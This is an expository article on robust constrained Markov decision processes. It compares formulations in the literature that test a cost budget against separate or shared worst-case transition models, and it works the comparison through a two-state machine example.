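# Shared and separate adversaries for reward and cost in robust constrained Markov decision processes

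## What is a robust constrained MDP, and where does the choice of adversary come in?

A robust constrained Markov decision process models a decision-maker who acts repeatedly, wants a high return, has to keep some cost within a budget, and knows only roughly how the system responds to each action. The model belongs to operations research and to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. It matters most where exceeding the budget does real damage. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because the real environment differs from the one in training.

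The usual remedy is to plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. "Worst" has a clear meaning when the decision-maker cares about only one quantity. It is less clear with both a return and a cost, because the model that gives the lowest return may give a fairly low cost. Some formulations therefore use a separate worst model for each quantity, while others use a single model for both. The literature describes an adversary choosing the worst model, so the first kind of formulation has separate adversaries for return and cost, and the second has a shared one.

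### Return, cost and budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. At each time step, the decision-maker sees the current state s, picks an action a and collects a reward r(s,a). The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities form the transition model P, also called the transition kernel. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

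A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and it may randomise. We write π(a|s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s. Other policies can also depend on the time or the whole history.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the return is the expected total:

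J_r(π,P) = E[ r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + … ]

Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that 1 − γ can also be read as the chance, at each step, that the process stops for good. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so a reward of 1 at each step adds up to 2.

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s,a) to each step. The expected discounted cost J_c(π,P) is the same sum with c in place of r, and the task is to maximise J_r(π,P) subject to J_c(π,P) ≤ b, where b is the budget. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) gives the example of a factory owner who must decide every month or year whether to repair a machine, and who wants a low working cost while keeping the opportunity cost under a ceiling. Sign conventions vary between papers. Varagapriya minimises a cost, and Wang and colleagues keep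 a "utility" above a floor. Multiplying the relevant payoffs and thresholds by −1 turns either problem into the form above.

For a fixed policy in a known model, the return solves a simple system of equations. Write v(s) for the return from starting state s. Then

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. One way to solve it is to start from any guess, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ. This procedure is a form of dynamic programming, and it finds an optimal policy if each update takes the best action in each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions.

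That last use no longer works with a budget, because the budget applies to the total cost over the whole run, and the best action in one state therefore depends on the cost incurred in the others. Varagapriya explains that these problems are usually solved with linear programming instead. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair under the policy, and in a known model both return and cost are linear in them.

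Another approach is to penalize policies that exceed the cost budget. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is the return minus λ times the excess of cost over budget, J_r(π,P) − λ(J_c(π,P) − b). If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough λ makes its Lagrangian arbitrarily low. If it stays within the budget, the Lagrangian is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. Choosing the policy first and then the λ that minimizes its Lagrangian therefore recovers the constrained problem. Algorithms often use the opposite order because the problem for a fixed λ is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, as *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, explains. In a single known model, the two orders give the same value under mild conditions; any difference between them is the duality gap.

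### Where the uncertainty set comes from

So far we have assumed that P is known. In practice, people estimate it from records or write it into a simulator. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warned that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often far from accurate. A policy that is optimal and well within budget under the assumed P may therefore be suboptimal and over budget when it runs.

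Robust methods replace the single transition model with an uncertainty set U, which contains every model the decision-maker considers plausible. The set usually surrounds a best guess, called the nominal model. Grand-Clément's basic method averages the observed transitions and admits every model whose probabilities all lie within some ε of that average, where ε can depend on the number of observations of each transition. Varagapriya writes each true probability as the observed one plus a bounded deviation, and requires the deviations for each state and action to sum to zero so that the probabilities still sum to one. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the training simulator as the nominal model. At each state and action, its set admits every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulator's. This divergence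 is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

If U is a confidence region built by a procedure that captures the true model 95% of the time, a guarantee that holds for every model in U also holds for the true model at least 95% of the time. Grand-Clément gives this argument for the return, and it applies equally to a budget. If U is too small, it will contain the true model less often than claimed, so the guarantee may not hold at the stated rate. Kim and Sreenath note the opposite danger, that preparing for every conceivable model makes policies overly pessimistic.

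Given U, two numbers describe how a policy does at worst:

- The robust return is the smallest J_r(π,P) over all P in U.
- The robust cost is the largest J_c(π,P) over all P in U.

The adversary is a way of describing these minimisations and maximisations. The decision-maker commits to a policy, and then an opponent, sometimes called "Nature", picks the model from U that does the most harm. This description is useful even if nobody actually wants to harm the drone, mainly because we have to specify what the opponent is trying to harm.

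### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

Finding the worst model can be very hard even for one fixed policy and one quantity. Grand-Clément reproduces a proof that the problem is NP-hard for general convex sets of models, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient general method exists. The proof shows that any method for solving it could also decide whether a directed graph has a round trip that visits every vertex exactly once, which is known to be NP-hard.

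The adversary's choice is difficult when the transitions out of different states depend on the same unknown parameter. For example, if a robot moves on a floor of unknown slipperiness and one number sets the slipperiness for many states, a value that hurts the robot in one place may help it in another. The adversary has to weigh all those effects together.

Rectangular sets have no such links. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of the other states. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the choice is also independent for each action. As a quick check, Grand-Clément suggests looking for a parameter that appears in the transitions out of two different states, or a constraint that ties them together. If there is one, the set is not s-rectangular.

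Now fix a policy π. With a rectangular set, the adversary's job is to choose, state by state, from a menu of allowed transition probabilities. But choosing state by state from a menu is exactly what an MDP is about. Grand-Clément accordingly rewrites the worst case as an "adversarial MDP". It has the same states, its "actions" in state s are the allowed transition probabilities U_s out of that state, and its payoff is the original reward with the sign reversed. Dynamic programming then applies again, and the Bellman equation picks up a minimum:

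v(s) = min over P_s in U_s of Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

This is the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Repeated substitution solves it as before, with the error shrinking by at least a factor γ each round. The minimising choices at the solution, one per state, form a single model in U. This model stays the same over time and is the worst one for π from every starting state. Each round requires minimising a linear function over every U_s, which takes little computation for many commonly used sets. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under rectangularity the main results of dynamic programming have natural robust counterparts.

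The robust cost is defined in the same way, with c in place of r and a maximum instead of a minimum. The two are calculated separately. The calculation with r finds the reward-worst model, the one in U that minimises the policy's return, without using c. The calculation with c finds the model that maximises the policy's cost, without using r. Wang and colleagues point out that this affects the Lagrangian. In a single known model, the sum of two value functions is the value function of the combined reward. This does not hold in general for two robust values, because their worst-case models may differ.

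Rectangularity also doesn't guarantee that a stationary policy is optimal. Stationary policies suffice when the model is known, even with a budget. But Varagapriya reports that earlier researchers found a robust constrained problem in which a time-dependent policy beats the best stationary one. Varagapriya still considers only stationary policies, for simplicity.

### A machine that earns and wears

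A very small example shows that the two worst cases can differ. It adapts a two-state process that *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs to study the duality gap.

A machine is either running or resting, and it starts running. It earns 1 and wears by 1 in each step it runs, and does neither in each step it rests. While the machine is running, the owner's policy is to try to rest it with probability x. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and the machine then rests for one step before running again. If the attempt fails, the machine keeps running. The owner knows only that q lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Earnings are the reward, wear is the cost, the discount factor is γ = 0.5, and the budget b caps the discounted wear.

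(Ma and colleagues ask for a minimum amount of discounted time in the resting state. Since the discounted time in the two states always adds up to 2, that is the same as a cap on running time.)

Write V_run and V_rest for the discounted earnings from each starting state. A resting machine earns nothing now and runs in the next step, so V_rest = V_run/2. A running machine earns 1, then rests with probability xq and runs on with probability 1 − xq:

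V_run = 1 + ½ [ (1 − xq) V_run + xq V_rest ]

Substituting V_run/2 for V_rest gives V_run = 1 + V_run/2 − xq V_run/4, and solving for V_run gives 2/(1 + xq/2). Wear follows exactly the same equations, since the machine wears 1 whenever it earns 1. Therefore, for every policy x and every model q,

J_r = J_c = 2/(1 + xq/2)

| How often the policy tries to rest | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
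| x = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 1/2 | 32/17 ≈ 1.88 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | 32/19 ≈ 1.68 |
| x = 1 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | 8/5 = 1.6 | 16/11 ≈ 1.45 |

Each entry is both the return and the cost. A policy that never tries to rest has value 2 for every q. For any other policy, the value falls as q rises, because the machine is then more likely to go to rest and spends less time running.

The uncertainty concerns one action in one state, so the set is rectangular and the robust Bellman equation applies. A running machine is worth twice as much as a resting one, so an adversary minimising earnings makes rest as likely as possible by picking q = 0.75. With x = 1 and a starting guess of zero, the successive estimates of V_run are 1, 1.125, 1.328, 1.377 and 1.421, and they converge to 16/11 ≈ 1.455. An adversary maximising wear makes rest as unlikely as possible by picking q = 0.25. The worst models for reward and cost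 are therefore at opposite ends of the range. The robust return is 16/(8 + 3x) and the robust cost is 16/(8 + x).

Earnings and wear are equal in every model, yet for x = 1/2 the robust return is 1.68 and the robust cost is 1.88. The return is the least this policy could earn, and the cost is the most it could wear the machine down. No machine in the set produces both values, because the lowest earnings come from a machine that rests too easily and the highest wear comes from one that rarely rests.

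Suppose the owner keeps x = 1/2 and sets a wear budget of 1.8. The policy passes on the reward-worst model, where the wear is 1.68, but fails on the cost-worst model, where it is 1.88. The policy, the budget and the set of plausible models are the same in both tests, so the owner has to decide which model to test the budget on.

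## Which formulations have been proposed, and which model does each one test the constraint on?

The machine's owner could test the wear budget on the model in which the machine earns the least, the one in which it wears the most, or one in which it does badly on some mixture of the two. Researchers have proposed five main formulations, which together cover all three options. In each, the decision-maker commits to a policy before the adversary picks a model. The formulations differ in what the adversary tries to harm and in whether it knows the multiplier when it picks.

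P_r(π) is policy π's reward-worst model, and P_c(π) is the policy's cost-worst model. For the machine with x = 1/2, P_r(π) has q = 0.75 and P_c(π) has q = 0.25.

### Separate adversaries

The most common formulation gives return and cost an adversary each:

maximise over π: min over P in U of J_r(π,P)

subject to: max over P′ in U of J_c(π,P′) ≤ b

P and P′ can differ, so the return comes from P_r(π) and the cost from P_c(π). For the machine, the return is 1.68 and the wear is 1.88.

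Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, call this objective R3C, for "robust return robust constraint". When worn parts or sensors that have lost their calibration make a physical system's operating conditions differ from those in training, the return can fall and the cost can exceed its budget. R3C is meant to protect against both.

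The method estimates the robust (worst-case) return and cost for each state, and updates each estimate with its own robust Bellman equation. It improves the policy using the return estimate minus λ times the cost estimate. The multiplier λ rises when the robust cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

In symbols, the Lagrangian here is

[min over P of J_r(π,P)] − λ ( [max over P′ of J_c(π,P′)] − b )

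Choosing the policy first and λ second recovers the constrained problem, as it does in a single known model. Mankowitz and colleagues use the opposite order, with λ in the outer optimisation, and alternate between small updates to λ and the policy. In both orders, one adversary minimises the return and the other maximises the cost, whatever the value of λ.

Not everyone uses separate adversaries for the same reason. Wang and colleagues want the policy with the best worst-case return among those that satisfy the constraint in every model in U. On this view there is one true but unknown model, and the two worst cases are separate guarantees about it. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) have the same aim in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. Their algorithm computes separate worst-case models for the reward and the constraint, and recomputes them as the policy changes. It first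 improves the policy's return and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the constraint, so it needs no Lagrangian. Ma and colleagues also use separate worst cases and no multiplier.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, argue instead that shifts in the environment can affect the objective and the constraints independently, for example through estimation errors. If the errors in the reward and cost estimates are unrelated, the worst-case return from one model and the worst-case cost from another can occur together.

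Zhang and colleagues also allow mixed policies, in which the decision-maker draws one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. They define the robust return of a mixed policy as the average of the robust returns of the policies in it. Each policy is therefore evaluated on its own worst model, as if the adversary saw which policy was drawn before choosing a model. An adversary that knew only the probabilities would have to choose one model for all the policies.

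Two further groups use the same pair of worst cases but combine them differently. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, fix a target return y and look for a policy for which the smaller of these two margins is at least zero:

[min over P of J_r(π,P)] − y  and  b − [max over P′ of J_c(π,P′)]

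They raise y if such a policy exists and lower it otherwise. The largest y for which one exists is the best robust return within the budget. A 2026 erratum withdraws the paper's main result, a guarantee for the algorithm, but does not affect the formulation.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses separate adversaries for return and peak cost. Its budget limits the highest cost reached along a trajectory, because a single large violation can be catastrophic even when the total cost is small. It also replaces the constrained problem with one that maximizes the smaller of two terms: the robust return divided by a large constant β, and the margin between the budget and the worst-case peak cost. Each term is still evaluated on its own worst-case model.

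There is also a half-robust variant. Mankowitz and colleagues define an objective called RC, for "robust constraint", which measures the return in the nominal model P_0 and the cost in the worst one:

maximise over π: J_r(π,P_0)

subject to: max over P′ in U of J_c(π,P′) ≤ b

They recommend it where changes in the environment are expected to affect the constraint much more than the return. Its constraint is the same as in R3C.

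### One worst model for both quantities

A simpler idea is to find the worst model for one quantity and use it for the other as well. With the reward-worst model, the problem becomes

maximise over π: J_r(π,P_r(π))

subject to: J_c(π,P_r(π)) ≤ b

The decision-maker chooses π, the adversary then chooses the model that minimises the return, and the budget applies to the cost under that model. If there is a multiplier, it also depends on that cost. For the machine with x = 1/2, return and wear are both 1.68.

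Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, presents this as the definition of the robust constrained MDP. Bossens adds that the worst case may be taken over the cost instead, which gives the mirror image:

maximise over π: J_r(π,P_c(π))

subject to: J_c(π,P_c(π)) ≤ b

Return and wear are now both 1.88. The constraint is the same as under separate adversaries, because J_c(π,P_c(π)) is the robust cost. Only the return differs, because no adversary minimizes it.

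Both versions are slightly ambiguous as defined. In the reward-worst version, several models may tie for the lowest return but have different costs, so the result of the budget test can depend on which one the calculation selects. Similarly, in the cost-worst version, models that tie for the highest cost may have different returns. Separate adversaries avoid this problem because each one uses only the value that the tied models share.

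### What Russel and colleagues define, and what their algorithm computes

Bossens attributes the reward-worst definition to *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020), but that paper poses a problem with separate adversaries. Russel and colleagues define one robust value for the objective, which is a cost, and another for the constraint, each with its own maximum over the uncertainty set. The problem is to minimise the first while keeping the second within budget. They describe its purpose in the same way, as a promise that the worst-case constraint cost will stay within the safety budget after deployment.

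They switch from two worst models to one when they derive a learning rule. They start from the Lagrangian with two worst models, one for each expectation, and work out how a small change in the policy would alter it. They then remark that the two kinds of cost are "coupled together in reality". A real system produces one trajectory, and both costs accumulate along it. From this they conclude that one can choose either worst model, depending on which kind of robustness has priority, and evaluate both expectations under it. Their formula for updating the multiplier, a few lines later, still uses the cost-worst model.

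Their pseudocode settles the matter differently:

1. At each step, it computes a worst-case distribution over next states from the objective alone.
2. It samples the next state from that distribution and records both the objective cost and the constraint cost.
3. At the end of the trajectory, it updates the policy with a weighted sum of the two totals.
4. It updates the multiplier with the constraint total from the same trajectory.

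So the published algorithm tests the budget on the reward-worst model, although the problem at the start of the paper tests it on the cost-worst one. (Step 1 takes a minimum where the definitions call for a maximum, apparently a slip in sign.)

Later descriptions of the work of Russel and colleagues seem to conflict because some refer to the algorithm and others to the problem it is meant to solve. Bossens writes that the algorithm makes either the value or the constraint robust. Bossens and Nitanda (2025) agree in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and object that the algorithm ignores at least one part of the problem. Kitamura and colleagues list Russel and colleagues among those who use the Lagrangian with two separate worst cases, which is true of the problem Russel and colleagues pose.

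Wang and colleagues make a different criticism, that the method estimates robust values but updates the policy with an ordinary, non-robust rule, which doesn't account for how the worst model changes with the policy. Sun and colleagues and Ma and colleagues repeat this criticism. None of the three mentions that the algorithm uses a single model for reward and cost, so readers can't tell from a citation of the 2020 paper which formulation an author has in mind.

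### The Lagrangian adversary

If one model has to serve for both quantities, choosing it by return alone or by cost alone seems arbitrary. Bossens objects that either choice leaves out the combined objective that the policy is really trying to improve. The proposed remedy is an adversary that minimises the Lagrangian itself:

P_L(π,λ) = the model in U that minimises J_r(π,P) − λ ( J_c(π,P) − b )

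Both return and cost are then evaluated in P_L. The full problem puts the multiplier on the outside:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − λ ( J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

Unlike the adversaries so far, this one's choice of model depends on λ. In the machine example, return and wear are equal in every model. If v is their shared value, the Lagrangian is v − λ(v − b), which equals (1 − λ)v + λb. When λ is below 1, the adversary minimises v by picking q = 0.75, the reward-worst model, and when λ is above 1, it maximises v by picking q = 0.25, the cost-worst model. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is the same for every model. In larger problems, the minimiser may be a third model that is fairly bad for both reward and cost.

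Bossens implements the adversary in two ways. The first uses the combined value (return minus λ times cost) to recompute the worst distribution over next states. The second trains an "adversarial policy" that outputs next-state probabilities given the current state and action. This adversary starts at the nominal model and gradually becomes more adversarial, with a penalty that discourages it from leaving the uncertainty set. It starts gradually because a policy that faces the worst case from the beginning of training may fail to learn patterns that matter in ordinary conditions.

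Bossens and Nitanda put the three choices in another order. In the common notation, they solve

max over π of min over P in U of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J_r(π,P) − λ ( J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

Here the multiplier λ is chosen after the model, so it can depend on the model. If the policy is over budget in some model, the adversary can pick that model and push the Lagrangian down without limit by increasing λ. If the policy is within budget in every model, the adversary does best by setting λ to zero and picking the model that gives the policy the lowest reward. This matches the paper's description, in which the optimisation concentrates on the constraints when the policy violates them and on the ordinary objective otherwise. In each round, however, the algorithm holds λ at its current value and searches for the worst model at that value, so in practice the adversary chooses the model for a fixed λ.

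### The case for a single simulator

Why share at all, when separate adversaries describe the goal so directly? Bossens and Nitanda offer an objection of principle and a practical one.

In principle, they say, the objective with separate adversaries does not represent "a single plausible transition kernel", because the worst cases usually come from different models. The machine's 1.68 and 1.88, for example, come from different values of q. On this view, the decision-maker is preparing for a combination of worst cases that no model in the uncertainty set produces.

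The practical objection to separate adversaries is that they need several transition models, one for the return and one for each constraint, so a problem with three constraints can require four. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a simulator, which maps a state and an action to the next state, a reward and a cost. One run samples both return and cost, but under only one transition model. A shared adversary needs only one model, and once that model and λ are fixed, standard MDP algorithms apply.

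Bossens and Nitanda use R3C to illustrate the difficulty. As they describe it, the method runs several simulators with different settings, each for one step from the current state, and combines the worst value with the worst cost. They object that this can't be done in a single simulator, that it works only for a discrete list of settings, and that the computation grows with the number of constraints. Bossens had earlier made a similar point, giving four as an example of the number of different dynamics such a method can handle.

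These objections apply more to R3C's implementation than to its definition, which allows any rectangular set. Sun and colleagues adjust a model step by step until it is the worst one for the current policy, once for the reward and once for the constraint, without using a fixed list of simulators. This takes more computation than finding one model, but it shows that separate adversaries are not limited to a handful of settings.

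### One adversary on a rectified penalty

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, also note that the worst adversary for the reward need not be the worst for the constraint, but they take this as a reason against sharing one adversary. The original problem contains two separate minimisations, which they say "cannot be merged into a single adversary". Adding λ times the constraint payoff to the reward and letting one adversary minimise the sum produces a different adversary from those in the original problem.

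Their setting is somewhat different from the others. The uncertainty comes from other agents, and their example is a car merging into a busy lane. Nearby drivers react to what the car does. An aggressive merge may provoke one of them to block it, and hesitation may encourage others to speed up. Ganguly and colleagues therefore replace the uncertain transition model with an opposing policy, which chooses its own action in every state. The next state depends on both actions plus random noise. Once the opposing policy is fixed, so are the probabilities of each next state, and it can play the part of P in the formulas above. (In their version the opponent's action can also affect the reward and the constraint payoff directly.)

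The problem they pose has separate adversaries, with one opposing policy minimising the return and another attacking the constraint. They don't solve it in that form, however. They replace it with a surrogate that has a rectified penalty. In the common notation, it is

max over π of min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − λ · max( 0, J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

Here λ is a large number that they fix in advance. In their analysis it grows with the number of training episodes T, as T^κ for some κ between 0 and 1/2. The multiplier is therefore set first, then the policy, then the adversary. A single minimisation covers the whole bracket, so return and cost again face the same adversary, although Ganguly and colleagues say that the surrogate decouples the reward and constraint problems.

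The change from the Lagrangian adversary is in what happens below the budget. The Lagrangian gives the policy credit for every unit of unspent budget, and the rectified penalty gives none. Take the machine with x = 1/2, b = 1.8 and λ = 2:

| | q = 0.75 (v ≈ 1.68) | q = 0.25 (v ≈ 1.88) | The adversary picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, v − 2(v − 1.8) | 1.92 | 1.72 | q = 0.25 |
| Rectified penalty, v − 2 max(0, v − 1.8) | 1.68 | 1.72 | q = 0.75 |

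The machine with q = 0.75 is 0.12 under budget. The Lagrangian adds twice that amount to its score, so the adversary avoids it. Without this addition, the machine's low earnings make it the more harmful choice. The rectified adversary switches to q = 0.25 only when λ exceeds 320/133 ≈ 2.41, while the Lagrangian adversary switches when λ exceeds 1. In both formulations, the model that tests the budget depends on λ, and what counts as a "high value" of λ depends on the returns at stake.

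The algorithm still separates the return from the constraint payoff in one way. The rule that turns a state and two actions into a next state is unknown, so Ganguly and colleagues learn it from data and keep a set of plausible rules. When the algorithm picks the opponent, it uses pessimistic estimates of the return and the constraint payoff, each minimised separately over the plausible rules. The two estimates for a single opponent can therefore use different rules.

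### The formulations side by side

The values of q below are for the machine with x = 1/2 and b = 1.8.

| Formulation | Model for the return | Model for the cost | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversaries | Reward-worst (q = 0.75) | Cost-worst (q = 0.25) | Mankowitz and colleagues (R3C); Wang and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Kitamura and colleagues; Ma and colleagues; Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for peak cost; Russel and colleagues, in the problem they pose |
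| Separate, with nominal return | Nominal | Cost-worst (q = 0.25) | Mankowitz and colleagues (RC) |
| Shared, reward-worst | Reward-worst (q = 0.75) | The same model | Russel and colleagues, in their algorithm; Bossens, as the basic definition |
| Shared, cost-worst | Cost-worst (q = 0.25) | The same model | An option in Russel and colleagues and in Bossens |
| Lagrangian adversary | Minimises the Lagrangian (for fixed λ, q = 0.75 if λ < 1 and 0.25 if λ > 1) | The same model | Bossens; Bossens and Nitanda |
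| Rectified penalty | Minimises return minus penalty (q = 0.75 if λ < 2.41 and 0.25 if λ > 2.41) | The same model | Ganguly and colleagues, with an opposing policy as the adversary |

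## Which formulations guarantee the constraint for every plausible model?

The usual reason for making a constrained problem robust is to guarantee that the policy stays within budget whichever model in U is the true one. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues seek a policy that satisfies the constraint against "the worst possible stochastic model" in the set. That phrase fits several formulations, because a model can be the worst for the return or the worst for the cost, and not all of these formulations guarantee that the policy stays within budget for every model in U.

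### The promise in symbols

The safety claim for a policy π is

for all P in U: J_c(π,P) ≤ b

This is the same as max over P in U of J_c(π,P) ≤ b. If the cost is at most b in every model, then the largest of those costs is at most b. Conversely, if the largest is at most b, so are all the others. (If no model attains the largest cost, the supremum replaces the maximum and nothing else changes.)

A formulation guarantees the constraint for every plausible model if it requires the policy's cost to stay within budget in the cost-worst model P_c(π), or imposes an equivalent condition. Three formulations impose this requirement directly: separate adversaries, the half-robust variant that measures the return in the nominal model, and the shared adversary that maximises cost.

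Give the machine's owner a wear budget of b = 1.9. The wear is highest at q = 0.25, where it equals 16/(8 + x), so the owner needs

16/(8 + x) ≤ 1.9, which means x ≥ 8/19 ≈ 0.421

Resting more often lowers earnings in every model, so the owner chooses x = 8/19 under all three formulations, but the formulations assign different returns to that policy. Separate adversaries give the robust return, 16/(8 + 24/19) = 19/11 ≈ 1.727. With a nominal model of q = 0.5, the half-robust variant gives 38/21 ≈ 1.810. The cost-worst model gives 1.9. All three formulations provide the same guarantee about wear, but only 1.727 is also a guaranteed lower bound on earnings across the plausible models.

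### Return and cost in the same sentence

Now suppose the owner wants to promise something about both quantities at once:

for all P in U: J_r(π,P) ≥ t and J_c(π,P) ≤ b

There is a single P in this statement, and return and cost both refer to it. One might therefore expect a single adversary to be the right test. But "for all" distributes over "and". Every model satisfies both conditions exactly when every model satisfies the first and every model satisfies the second. The statement is therefore equivalent to

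min over P in U of J_r(π,P) ≥ t, and max over P′ in U of J_c(π,P′) ≤ b

The second model is labelled P′ because the two searches are now independent. The optimal value of the problem with separate adversaries is the largest t for which some policy meets both conditions. Varagapriya writes the problem in essentially this way, with an extra variable z that bounds the objective, one maximum over the uncertainty set for that bound, and another maximum over the same set for each constraint.

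This answers part of the complaint by Bossens and Nitanda that separate worst cases do not represent a single plausible model. The two worst cases do come from different models, but both bounds still hold for every plausible model. With x = 8/19, the machine earns at least 1.727 and wears by at most 1.9. If the true q is 0.5, it earns 1.810 and wears by 1.810, which satisfies both bounds.

Robust optimisation, the wider study of decisions under uncertain data, has the same structure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) define the robust counterpart of an uncertain problem as minimising the largest value of the objective over the uncertainty set, subject to the constraints holding for every element of that set. Researchers in the field describe the uncertainty as constraint-wise, because each constraint must hold for all the data that could affect it, and links between the data of different constraints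 make no difference.

Suppose a factory stocks two parts, and the two suppliers' delays can add up to at most ten days. The delays are linked, since the suppliers cannot both be ten days late. But the factory must choose its stocks before it learns who is late, and either supplier alone could use up all ten days. It therefore needs ten days of stock of each part, just as it would if the delays were independent. The link would help only if the factory could learn the delays before buying.

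The argument works for two promises joined by "and", but not for a promise about a sum. Suppose the owner of the machine cared about earnings minus twice the wear, measured on the same machine. With x = 8/19, earnings and wear are both v, so the score is −v, which is −1.9 at worst. Combining the two separate worst cases gives 1.727 − 3.8 ≈ −2.07, which no machine in the set produces. One shared adversary is therefore the right choice for a weighted sum, and two separate ones are over-cautious, but a budget is not a weighted sum.

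### Testing the budget where the machine earns least

With a shared reward-worst model, the owner tests wear at q = 0.75, the value that minimises earnings. The test is now

16/(8 + 3x) ≤ 1.9, which means x ≥ 8/57 ≈ 0.140

The owner picks x = 8/57 and gets a return of exactly 1.9. In the cost-worst model, the wear under this policy is 16/(8 + 8/57) = 57/29 ≈ 1.966, which is over budget.

Under this policy, wear falls steadily as q rises and reaches 1.9 only at q = 0.75, so the policy exceeds the budget in every model in the set except the one used for the test. The "robust" formulation is less safe here than ignoring the uncertainty and planning for q = 0.5, which would have led the owner to choose x = 4/19 ≈ 0.211, with wear of at most 76/39 ≈ 1.949.

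This happens because earnings and wear rise and fall together, so the reward-worst model is the most lenient model in U for testing the budget. Many applications share this pattern to some extent, since a machine, vehicle or network that does more work also uses more of whatever the budget limits. The formulation does better where return falls as cost rises. If the main danger is a crash that ends the rewards and also incurs the cost, one model may well be the worst for both, and then the reward-worst test is enough. But confirming this requires finding the cost-worst model anyway.

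The published algorithm by Russel and colleagues uses a worst case computed from the objective alone. Neither it nor the basic definition in Bossens can guarantee the constraint for every plausible model without a further argument that the worst cases for the objective and the constraint coincide.

### The Lagrangian adversary with an unlimited multiplier

The Lagrangian adversary gives the same problem as separate adversaries if the policy comes first, the adversary then controls both the model and the multiplier λ, and λ has no upper limit. This adversary raises λ without limit if the policy is over budget in any model, and otherwise sets λ to zero and minimises the return. A policy's score is therefore its robust return if it keeps to the budget in every model, and −∞ otherwise. Maximising that score is the problem with separate adversaries. Bossens and Nitanda use this order, but describe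 their objective as a "related problem" to the one with separate worst cases.

The order in which the adversary picks P and λ doesn't matter, because consecutive minimisations can be swapped. One adversary can replace two here because it never has to attack return and cost at the same time.

The argument supports Bossens and Nitanda's claim that the optimal policy for their objective satisfies the worst-case constraints and also has the best worst-case return. They derive this from complementary slackness (the rule that at an optimum either the multiplier is zero or the constraint holds with equality) and the existence of a policy that is strictly within budget under all the dynamics in the set. The claim requires only that some policy stays within budget in every model, even if it uses the whole budget.

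The argument fails if λ is chosen before the policy, as in Bossens. The adversary can then no longer raise λ in response to an unsafe policy, and the result is in general only an upper bound on the value of the constrained problem.

### What a cap on the multiplier changes

No algorithm works with an infinite multiplier. Bossens and Nitanda assume for their convergence analysis that the multipliers stay below some constant, which we can call B. With λ restricted to the range from 0 to B, the adversary's best choice in a given model is λ = 0 if the policy is within budget there and λ = B if it is over. The objective becomes

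max over π of min over P in U of [ J_r(π,P) − B · max( 0, J_c(π,P) − b ) ]

This is a rectified penalty with one adversary, the same form that Ganguly and colleagues use for their drivers in a busy lane. An unsafe policy now gets a low but finite score instead of −∞, so it can outscore a safe one.

It cannot be very unsafe, though. Assume that returns are never negative and never exceed H, and that at least one policy π_0 keeps to the budget in every model. That policy pays no penalty, so its score is its robust return, which is at least 0. The optimal policy π* scores at least as well, and its score is a minimum over models, so for every P in U

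J_r(π*,P) − B · max( 0, J_c(π*,P) − b ) ≥ 0

Rearranging gives

max( 0, J_c(π*,P) − b ) ≤ J_r(π*,P)/B ≤ H/B

The excess over budget is at most H/B in every model. With several constraints, H/B limits the sum of the excesses in any one model. If the best robust return under the budget, v*, is known, replacing the 0 in the argument with v* improves the bound to (H − v*)/B.

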